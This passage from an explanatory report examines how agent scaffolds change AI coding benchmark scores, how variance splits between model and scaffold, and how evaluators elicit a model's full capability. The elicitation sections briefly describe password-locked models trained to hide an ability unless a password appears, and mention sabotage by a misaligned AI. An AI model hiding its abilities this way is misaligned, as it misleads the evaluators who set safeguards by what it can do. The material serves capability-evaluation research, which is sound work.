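Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Model* that the trend depends on the kind of work. In the public SWE-bench Verified results they examined, OpenHands' lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 9.6 points to 4.1.

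They then ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead fell from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest, a difference of ten tasks that could be due to chance. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the oldest, R1, very little and the middle models more. The newest, V4-Pro, scored nearly the same in both scaffolds, with 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

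Hu and colleagues suggest that R1 was too weak to use OpenCode's tools reliably, while V4-Pro could manage without them. The run records fit this account. In OpenCode, R1 made about eight tool calls per task, compared with 35 for the next model, V3. A scaffold may therefore help mid-range models most, since they can use the tools but still need them.

The opposite trend appeared on ProgramBench, where the agent receives a working program and must write a whole repository that behaves the same way. In a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest Qwen and DeepSeek models consistently did better in OpenCode. Hu and colleagues then ran those two models on all 200 tasks with scaffolds including NanoHarness, which they made by adding five parts to mini-SWE-agent.

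| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| NanoHarness | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

Specialised sub-agents were the most useful addition. On their own, they raised Qwen's score by 5.9 points and DeepSeek's by 4.5. They study the original program, compare its output with the new version's and review the result. Tools for reading, writing and finding files added 4.6 points for Qwen and 3.5 for DeepSeek. General sub-agents for stages such as design and coding lowered both scores. Shortening the record also lowered them, by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because the models lost details they needed later.

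When the task was to recreate jq, a program for processing data, the model in mini-SWE-agent tried the original program 133 times, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it tried the original 43 times, and its version passed 68%. On another task, the number of trials rose from 3 to 45 with NanoHarness, and the score rose from 62% to 75%. NanoHarness seems to have helped the model explore enough without wasting its budget.

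Hu and colleagues limited each run to 300 steps instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000, which may have favoured the richer scaffolds because a model can often do more per step in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. They also turned off the models' reasoning mode, as Starace did, so both studies may overstate how much a scaffold adds in normal use.

### Small models on a home computer

The largest recent gains come from models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, each in five scaffolds. The 18 tasks required the agent to produce files, which were scored from 0 to 1. Mingbird, which Wang and Huang built for small models, had the highest average at every size. Its smallest lead was 0.075, over the next-best scaffold with the largest model, and its largest was 0.819,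 over the lowest-scoring scaffold.

In 127 of 357 runs, the agent left none of the required files, and 85 of those runs ended normally, as if the work were complete. This happened in 6% of runs with Mingbird and 69% with mini-SWE-agent. For the smallest model, the most important part of Mingbird was a rule against repeating the same action, and removing it lowered the score by 0.411. Turning off the checks Mingbird runs before letting the model finish made no clear difference to the average score at any model size.

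*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), an earlier paper on the scaffold, reports that a small Gemma model scored 0.821 with it and 0.271 with the best of three other scaffolds. With those three, 53 of 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although each was allowed at least 90 minutes. According to Wang and Huang, small models contain a good deal of information about a task's subject but not about how to carry the task out, such as when to check that a file exists.

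Wang and Huang explain why these results do not settle whether dependence on the scaffold falls with model size. A scaffold that fails with every small model stays near zero while Mingbird improves, so the gap between them grows with size. At the top of the size range, Mingbird and another scaffold, goose, both got perfect scores on eight of the 18 tasks, so the gap between them shrinks. The 3.7-billion-parameter model belongs to a different family from the others, which produces a peak in the middle. A researcher could report any of these three trends by choosing which scaffolds and models to compare.

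The decline in scaffold gains is easier to see over a much wider range of models. Small models using mini-SWE-agent often ended up with no files, but strong models do about as well with it as with Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large contrast.

Somewhat larger open models can still depend heavily on the scaffold. Wang and Huang cite a test by Zhao and colleagues (2026) of three lightweight coding models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 44 points. The counts in *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) imply that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 66 of 412 tasks in Codex and 2 of 413 in mini-SWE-agent.

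### Why gains might fade

The simplest reason scaffold gains shrink is that a strong model leaves little room for improvement, as with GPT-5.5 on Arjmandi's contest problems. Even when scores are well below 100%, the gain in points can shrink while the scaffold prevents the same share of failures. A scaffold that prevents a fifth of a model's failures adds ten points to a score of 50% but only two to a score of 90%.

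This doesn't fully explain why the gains shrink on bug fixes. In the public results that Hu and colleagues collected, switching from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands removed 29% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures but only 16% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained almost nothing from OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro, even though it failed about two-thirds of the tasks.

Training is a likely cause of the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may have been trained specifically on tasks like bug fixing, which would make them less dependent on the scaffold for those tasks. But training can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. *The best way to define a harness is as a “situated agent”* (2026) reports that Meta trained its model Muse Spark 1.2 together with its coding agent, Muse Code. Such training could reduce the need for elaborate prompts but still cause a model to score lower with an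 unfamiliar scaffold, as OpenAI's models seem to do with Claude Code on ShellBench.

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested directly how much of a scaffold's benefit a model can gain through training instead. They put a small model in a scaffold that searches for solutions, recorded the searches, and trained a second model, the student, to reproduce them without the scaffold. The tasks were matching nested brackets and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target.

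A student the same size as the original model never matched that model with its scaffold, even with more examples or longer training. Larger students matched it and eventually did better. But a same-size student could match a simpler scaffold on familiar bracket problems. In arithmetic, a model trained to write out more intermediate steps matched a scaffolded model that wrote fewer.

The pattern also held on competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6% in a scaffold that called it 85 times to generate separate solutions and then combine them. A student of the same size levelled off near 36%, but one with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

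Gai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. As an illustration, suppose a model looking at a map of one-way streets can tell only whether a street leads directly from one place to another. A scaffold can use the model to find out whether any route connects two distant places. The scaffold keeps a list of places reached so far, uses the model to find where the streets out of each one lead, and adds the new places until it reaches the destination or has no places left to check. Each question is a simple look-up, but the number of steps grows with the map.

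A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of successive operations before each word it writes. Gai and colleagues prove that no transformer of practical size can solve the route problem for every map in one pass. The proof assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. The result still holds if the model writes some reasoning first, as long as the length of that reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the map's size.

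Current models can write far more reasoning than that, so they have room to keep a list of visited places themselves. The theory is therefore compatible with shrinking scaffold gains, because newer models are often larger and reason for longer. It also suggests that the gains can grow again with a harder task or a more complex scaffold. The scaffold must still do some of the work, since only it can run a command or select what to remove when the context window is full.

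### Where gains remain large in late 2026

The clearest large gains for frontier models are on ARC-AGI-3, where a scaffold that preserves the model's memory of the game added about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5's scores differed by up to 27 points between scaffolds. The gain on ProgramBench was smaller, at seven to nine points for two strong open-weight models. All three benchmarks require the agent to explore or work for a long time, so how it handles information and wasted effort matters more.

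Guo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 varied by 18 points across scaffolds. This older figure exaggerates the scaffold's effect, because the lowest score rose by 12 points after the maintainers repaired the faulty tasks.

Scaffolds now make much less difference on more routine work. On SWE-bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that only one of six scaffold comparisons for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 was statistically significant, with a gap of 1.7 points. Outside programming, *What Does a Harness Buy?* rules out a difference of more than two points between its three scaffolds on 400 spreadsheet tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

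## How much of a score is due to the model and how much to the scaffold?

The shares due to the model and the scaffold depend on which models and scaffolds a study compares. In an experiment with three closely matched models, the scaffold accounted for 88% of the variation in average scores. In another, which compared three finished scaffolds and included one clearly weaker model, it accounted for 9%. On public leaderboards, which mix models of very different strength, the scaffold's share is closer to 9%.

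### Splitting a table of scores

Let B(M, H) be the score of model M in scaffold H. If every model runs in every scaffold, the results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each scaffold. Each score is then the sum of four parts:

B(M, H) = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

A model's effect is its average score minus the overall average. A scaffold's effect is its average score minus the same overall average. The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting the overall average and both effects.

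The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. In a complete table, the variances of the model effect, the scaffold effect and their interaction add up to the variance of the scores, so each accounts for a share of the total. Squaring exaggerates differences in the size of the effects, so if scaffolds move scores twice as far as models do, they account for four times as much of the variance.

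### The Binding Constraint Thesis

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of similar ability, changing the scaffold often moves scores at least as much as changing the model. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis.

Part of their case comes from control theory, the study of systems that use feedback to correct themselves. They treat the scaffold as the controller and the model as the part it controls. Because the model depends on the scaffold for everything it sees and remembers, they conclude that recovering from errors is a property of the scaffold. That conclusion goes too far, because although a scaffold has to report an error before the model can respond, the model nearly always responded without further prompting in the runs that Li and colleagues examined.

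Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds built for the experiment. Each model attempted 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice in each scaffold. The minimal scaffold keeps the whole record, returns raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The improved scaffold shortens the record, offers fewer tools, returns clearer errors and retries failed calls. The full scaffold adds a check after each step, detects repeated actions and can go back to an earlier state.

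| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

Kimi scored 59.0% in the improved scaffold. The overall average is 58.1%, Kimi's effect is −0.9 points and the scaffold's effect is −0.1 points, which leaves 1.9 points for the interaction between the model and the scaffold.

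The three scaffold effects are −4.9, −0.1 and 5.1, so their variance is (4.9² + 0.1² + 5.1²)/3, or about 16.7 squared points. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the models and 1.8 for the interaction. The scaffold therefore accounts for 88% of the variance, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

Zhang and colleagues report instead that scaffold variance is 7.8 times model variance. They divide the average variance within each row (18.5) by the average variance within each column (2.4). *MedicalHarness* (2026) points out that both averages include the interaction. The interaction is 1.8 here, so without it the averages would be 16.7 and 0.6, and the ratio would be about 30.

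### Could the differences between models be chance?

Both ratios divide by a very small number, so it matters how much of that number is noise. On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found that reruns of the same agent had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points. On 100 tasks, the standard deviation would be about √5 times as large, or 1.6 to 4.0 points. With that much noise, three equally good models with two runs each would show an average variance of 0.8 to 5.4 within a scaffold. The observed variance between models, 2.4, is within that range, so the models may not differ at all. The variance between scaffolds, 18.5, is far above it.

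Noise doesn't explain why the scaffold variance is larger, because it adds about the same amount to both averages and so pulls their ratio towards 1. But it does make the ratio of 7.8 unreliable. The first set of runs alone gives 8.7, and the second gives 6.8.

The repeated runs suggest much less noise, since the two scores differ by at most one point in all nine combinations. Even at the lowest noise level that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, all nine pairs would be that close in about one in 500 experiments. The models may have been unusually consistent, or the runs may not have been fully independent.

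The models' ranking is fragile. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals, in which two models swap places from one scaffold to another. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

The scaffolds may also have had an unusually large effect because every run had tight limits of 50 steps and 4,096 tokens per reply. In the minimal scaffold, the models often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps. With Lin and colleagues' bash-only scaffold, GPT-5.4 solved 75.2% of the full benchmark, about 12 points above even the full scaffold's score here. They may have used a higher reasoning setting, but the gap suggests that all three scaffolds here held the model back, especially the minimal one.

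### Three finished scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues compared scaffolds that people use. They ran three open-weight models at their highest reasoning settings in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode, with one counted attempt at each of the 642 tasks. Pi and OpenCode have tools for reading, searching and editing, which mini-SWE-agent lacks. Every model had a context window of a million tokens and no limit on turns. The numbers in brackets are successes on the 51 hardest tasks.

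| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) | 7.5 |

Kimi's 1.7-point gap could easily be chance, because it is the only significant one among six comparisons for GLM and Kimi. Inkling's deficit in Pi is real, however, and on the hardest tasks it amounts to 11 successes out of 51.

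Attempts got one rerun if they ran out of time without passing or if an infrastructure failure stopped them. This may have slightly narrowed the gaps between scaffolds, because slow scaffolds got a second try.

The scaffold had more effect on token use, at least for Kimi, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. How the agent spent its time depended mainly on the model. In every scaffold, GLM and Kimi spent at least 30% of their time on testing, building and automatic code checks, while Inkling spent 42% to 51% on reading and searching. Runs in which the agent tested the code after its last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, even after Dan and colleagues adjusted for scaffold, programming language and run length.

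### Why both results can hold

Splitting Dan and colleagues' nine scores in the same way as Zhang and colleagues' gives almost the opposite result.

| Source of variance | Zhang and colleagues (squared points) | Dan and colleagues (squared points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 16.7 (88%) | 1.6 (9%) |
| Model | 0.6 (3%) | 14.7 (80%) |
| Interaction | 1.8 (9%) | 2.1 (11%) |

The choice of models explains much of the contrast. Zhang and colleagues picked models that scored within 0.8 points of one another on a coding leaderboard, so a small model effect was likely. If they had added a fourth model that scored 20 points below the other three's average in every scaffold, the model variance would have risen from 0.6 to about 75, and the scaffold variance would have stayed at 16.7.

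Dan and colleagues' table contains a model of this kind, Inkling, which averages 88.5%, compared with 96.2% for GLM and 97.1% for Kimi. Without Inkling, the variances fall to 0.2 for the model, 0.1 for the scaffold and 0.3 for the interaction, all small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not refute the Binding Constraint Thesis, which covers only models of similar ability, but it does show that two similar models can score about the same in three quite different scaffolds.

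The scaffolds differ too. Zhang and colleagues designed theirs to differ widely, and left basic features such as retries out of the minimal one. Mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode are finished programs whose developers have already fixed the most damaging faults. GLM and Kimi were also so close to the maximum score that even a much better scaffold could have added only three or four points.

Dan and colleagues' own split also differs, because they divided the variance of single outcomes rather than of average scores. They found that the task explains 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% is variation in how particular runs fared on particular tasks.

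The 0.29% and the 9% in the table describe nearly the same differences. The 0.29% is much smaller because it is a share of the variance in single outcomes, which are either 0 or 100 and so vary far more than averages do. With an average success rate of 93.9%, that variance is 0.939 × 0.061, or about 570 squared points, and the scaffold's 1.6 squared points are 0.28% of it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the variance of single outcomes would be about 2,430 squared points, and the scaffold would explain only 0.7% of it, even though it moved the average score by ten points.

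The 65.0% may also include some of the scaffold's influence. If Pi helps with one task and hurts with another, the two effects cancel in the average. With one attempt per combination, nobody can separate such effects from luck.

### Separate ability scores for models and scaffolds

Most published results do not form a complete table. Item-response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams, offers a way to combine them. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give every model an ability θ_M, every scaffold an ability θ_H and every task a difficulty β. The chance of success is

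P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_M + θ_H − β))

They fitted these numbers to public results from four coding benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 has an ability of 2.61, Claude Code −0.71 and Terminus-KIRA 0.73. On a task of difficulty 2, the formula gives Opus a 47% chance of success in Claude Code and 79% in Terminus-KIRA. On an easy task of difficulty −1, the chances are 95% and 99%. Switching scaffolds therefore changes the chance of success by 32 percentage points on the harder task but only four on the easier one, which is another reason scaffold gaps look small near the maximum score.

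The formula assumes that a scaffold adds the same ability to every model. Ge and colleagues had to leave out agents that use several models or do not disclose their model. The estimates of scaffold ability are shaky because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data. Claude Code's low estimate comes entirely from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where repairs to faulty tasks later raised one model's score in Claude Code by 12 points.

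Ge and colleagues tested the method by predicting results for pairs of model and scaffold that they had held back. They measured accuracy by how often a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. The method scored 93.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 92.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Using only each task's average success rate scored 85.2% and 83.9%, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard.

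Ge and colleagues conclude that the model's and scaffold's abilities add up without interacting, but this measure is a weak test of that conclusion. In a related test on SWE-bench Verified, a formula that used only the larger of the two abilities scored 93.7%, compared with 93.9% for their sum.

In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) tested whether model and scaffold abilities simply add up by including a term for each model-scaffold pair. The term significantly improved the fit on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the abilities do not simply add up, but the term was small.

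Bulut also estimated how much of the variance in ability is due to the model and how much to the scaffold. Across 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 53% and the scaffold for 38%. Those figures are unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap properly, the model accounted for 81%, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing of the two for 5%. The scaffold's share is still uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the overlap is much better, the model accounted for 91%, the scaffold for 5% and the pairing for 4%.

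Knowing the scaffold as well as the model did little to improve Bulut's score predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut's method was off by an average of 7.4 points for model-scaffold pairs it had not seen, compared with 7.2 points when the prediction was just the average of the same model's other runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the errors were 4.1 and 4.9 points.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that their thesis would be in tension with this line of research if scaffold abilities consistently varied less than model abilities. Scaffold abilities do vary less on both leaderboards, but the models there range from several years old to nearly new, so the result applies to choosing among all of them, not among a few that are almost tied. The data also come from teams that chose their own models and scaffolds, so the shares don't measure how scores would change if someone switched only the model or only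 the scaffold.

### Ranking models or ranking agent systems

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses the split between model and scaffold to measure how reliable a ranking is. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when score differences would persist under new test conditions of the same kind. On nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, it was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking particular agent systems on new tasks, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves across new tasks and new scaffolds.

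More tasks cannot close this gap. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking would be

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MH / n)

where σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MH is the variance of the interaction and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability on these benchmarks by at most 0.10.

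Hardy and colleagues found no sign that scores varied more with the model than with the scaffold overall, which seems to conflict with Bulut's results. The scaffolds they compared are probably the reason. Six of the nine benchmarks have only two scaffolds, and on the coding benchmark one of the two is HAL Generalist, with which o3 solved no tasks, probably because of a fault. They also estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. That would fit with a scaffold being able to change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average score much.

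### Hardware and time limits

When teams run agents on their own machines, differences in hardware get mixed in with the effects of the model and the scaffold. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured the effect of hardware alone by running one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. The score was six points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

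The strictest setting gave each task exactly the processing power and memory that the benchmark specifies, and shut the task down if it exceeded them even briefly. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts there. Allowing three times the specified resources cut that to 2.1%, but the score did not change detectably, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway.

When the limits were removed altogether, errors fell by another 1.6 points but the score rose by almost four, so the extra resources must have helped agents solve tasks that they would otherwise have failed. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing several large software packages. Under tight limits, the installation runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Models that write the mathematics from scratch avoid this problem. A memory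 limit can therefore favour one model over another even when both use the same scaffold.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. In a test of 227 tasks with ten attempts at each, providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.5 points. Anthropic has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, perhaps because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this.

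Slow responses affect scores most when time limits are tight. On SWE-bench Pro V2, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 runs reached the 50-minute limit. Of those, 65 passed with the code they had written by then, so more time could have raised the score by at most two points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has new limits on time, processing power and memory, set using Anthropic's method. Frontier models now rarely run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5.

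## How should a model's ability as an agent be judged?

The right test depends on what someone wants to know. A researcher may ask which of two models is better under equal conditions. A buyer wants to know how well a finished product will work, and a safety evaluator wants to know the most a model could do if someone tried hard to get the best performance from it. People often use a single score for all three purposes.

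| Question | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better under equal conditions? | Every model in one common scaffold | The scaffold may suit some models better than others |
| What will a buyer get? | Each model in its native scaffold | The score reflects the product as well as the model |
| What is the most a model could do? | The best of several scaffolds tuned for that model | The score is only a minimum |

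### What each test gets wrong

CAIS runs every model in the same scaffold, Terminus-2, to make its comparisons fair. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%, a lead slightly larger than chance would explain. The developers' own results reverse the order, with GPT-5.4 at 57.7% and Opus 4.6 at 53.4%. CAIS's test is good evidence that Opus does better when a terminal is its only tool, but weaker evidence that Opus is the better coding model, because the GPT models did better in Codex.

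Testing native scaffolds avoids that problem but creates others. Developers choose their own time limits and reasoning settings, so a buyer learns more if one evaluator runs all the products on the same tasks and reports what they cost. Even then, the results may not apply to a product's next release or to a company that plans to put the model in its own software. Products may also need small changes before a test. Epoch AI's own scaffold reminds the model of its remaining token budget after every turn. Epoch AI now also runs Claude Code and Codex, and it added a tool to both that lets the model check its token use.

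To estimate the most a model could do, an evaluator tunes several scaffolds on practice tasks, picks the best and runs it on new tasks, so that a lucky score in practice does not inflate the estimate. Comparing models this way can be unfair, because a team may work on scaffolds for one model for a month and for another for only a day.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends both proper elicitation and consistent testing across models. These aims conflict if consistency means identical prompts and tools. They are easier to combine if the evaluator gives every model the same tuning budget and practice tasks but lets the resulting scaffolds differ.

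### Why a low score does not show inability

In terms of the scores B(M, H), the most that model M could do is

C(M) = the highest B(M, H) over all the scaffolds someone could build

Apart from chance and grading errors, any measured score is at or below C(M). A model that completes a task in one scaffold can do the task, but a failure shows only that the model did not complete it in that scaffold. For example, someone who saw only o3's score of zero in HAL Generalist might have concluded that o3 could not fix bugs.

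This matters most when a company relies on a model being unable to do something dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and that the company adapted its safeguards to what each model can do. In the same month, OpenAI reported that changing two memory settings nearly tripled the ARC-AGI-3 score of one of those models, Sol. This result shows how much a test with a plain scaffold can underestimate a current model, though it doesn't show that the self-improvement tests missed anything.

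AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that tests give a lower bound on ability, while a safety decision needs an upper bound. Testing a finite number of scaffolds cannot provide a strict upper bound, so evaluators have to add a safety margin. METR's example protocol (2024) first adjusts the measured score for improvements that others might make later, then compares it with the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and further tuning has rarely added more than ten points on similar tasks. A score of 35% would leave some room, but 45% would not.

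The margin also has to allow for abilities that people discover while the model is in use. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) notes that researchers have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities long after a model's release. The risk is greater if the developer publishes the model's weights, because others can then retrain the model as well as build new scaffolds for it.

### When evaluators stop trying

No evaluator can try every scaffold, so each needs a rule for when to stop. METR's 2024 guidance is still a standard reference. In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes pointed to METR's protocol, among other guides, for questions such as scaffold design (NAAIMES, 2026).

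METR's accompanying elicitation guidelines, also from 2024, start from a capable general-purpose scaffold. At a minimum, the model can reason in writing, use a command line and manage long tasks. It should also have had basic training in following instructions and using tools. The evaluator runs it on practice tasks, reads the failed trajectories and sorts the failures into three groups:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. An agent that repairs one username validator and submits without checking, with plenty of budget left, has probably failed in this way.
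- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for the task at hand that might cause trouble elsewhere. An agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens is one example.

The evaluator can stop after dealing with every spurious failure and all other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important causes is enough. The evaluator then runs a separate set of test tasks. If a spurious failure occurs there, the evaluator either fixes it and reruns the task or counts the run as a success, but real failures still count. The final score is therefore an estimate of what a moderate amount of further work would achieve.

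An outsider can check this by reading the failed test runs and the reason given for each. METR also lists warning signs. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, while a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks suggests the scaffold has become too specialised. Finally, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to do so.

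METR also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators can't recover an ability they know is there, their methods are too weak. *The Elicitation Game* uses such models to compare elicitation techniques.

METR based these rules more on experience than on experiments. When it published them, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations informed guesses. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* also warns that the method will overestimate a model's ability if evaluators treat real failures as spurious.

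The UK's AI Security Institute summarises its own checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help. They also record failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and its summary gives no score or budget at which to stop.

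The institute also considers who might misuse the model. A lone amateur may know only simple prompts, while a well-funded group could build a multi-agent scaffold and pay for many attempts, so the most a model could do depends on which kind of user the evaluator is trying to match. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance by about as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would have.

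*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, also from the institute, points out that a pass rate doesn't show how much further effort would raise it. Evaluators can get some idea by plotting the score after each round of tuning, but a plateau may reflect the limits of their method rather than those of the model.

### What companies and the EU require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that seven include commitments on elicitation. OpenAI's policy calls for the best available scaffolds and the most capable settings, and treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Google DeepMind seeks to test models with appropriate scaffolding so that its assessment also covers the systems people are likely to build with those models. Meta considers the tools and scaffolds that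 a particular attacker might use, and Microsoft extrapolates to the resources such an attacker would have.

Amazon's policy refers to "maximal capability evaluations" that determine the outer bounds of a model's critical abilities. By the reasoning above, no test can determine those bounds without an added margin, so OpenAI's wording is more accurate.

Anthropic has changed its approach since METR's comparison. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. For the risk of sabotage by a misaligned AI, an early version of that argument may rely heavily on what the model cannot do, so its strength would depend on how well the model's abilities were elicited.

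The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, requires developers who sign the code to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which includes adapting scaffolds, tools and computation. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could manage, and it must also match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding. These two matching requirements concern the most the model could do and what users will get, respectively.

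The code also lets a developer skip independent external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. A scaffold that suited only the older model could make the new one look safer than it is. The code requires a wide safety margin for measurement error, which should cover this problem if the developer recognises it.

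The code has no numerical stopping rule either, but it does cover resources. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Teams must also have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers to fix bugs or refusals that artificially lower scores.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's elicitation requirements with the practices eight developers had reported. These include flexible token limits in cyberattack tests and pass@5 results in weapons-related tests. Pass@5 overstates what an ordinary user gets, but it is a sensible measure of misuse when an attacker can try five times and tell which attempt worked.

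Signing the code is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and that the European Commission's powers to enforce the relevant rules began in August 2026.

### The effect on trend lines

A chart of scores over time can mislead whether or not the scaffold changes. A fixed scaffold may lack tools that newer models are trained to use, or limit them to a context window far smaller than they can handle, so the chart would understate progress, perhaps more for one developer's models than another's. If the scaffold improves, the chart combines progress in scaffolds with progress in models.

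Running both models in both scaffolds can separate the two, but not always neatly. Take these invented scores:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 68% |
| New model | 70% | 75% |

The total rise is 15 points. If the scaffold changes first, it adds eight points and the model adds seven. If the model changes first, it adds ten and the scaffold adds five. Both accounts are correct, and they differ because the new scaffold helps the old model more than the new one.

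For its own upgrade in February 2026, Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number and reran key models. This keeps the new series consistent, but it requires access to old models, many of which developers eventually withdraw.

A combined trend is still useful for predicting what people will be able to do with AI, since they will use new scaffolds as well as new models. For safety, however, it can date a risk too late. If someone finds a scaffold in December that lets a model released in June do something dangerous, a chart of published scores would put the advance in December, although the risk had existed since June.

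### What to publish with a score

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold in seven parts. Their examples come from the full scaffold in their experiment.

| Part | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Computing environment, network access, time and step limits | Sealed environment, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
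| Tools | Tool list, request format, error messages | Only tools relevant to the task, with structured error messages |
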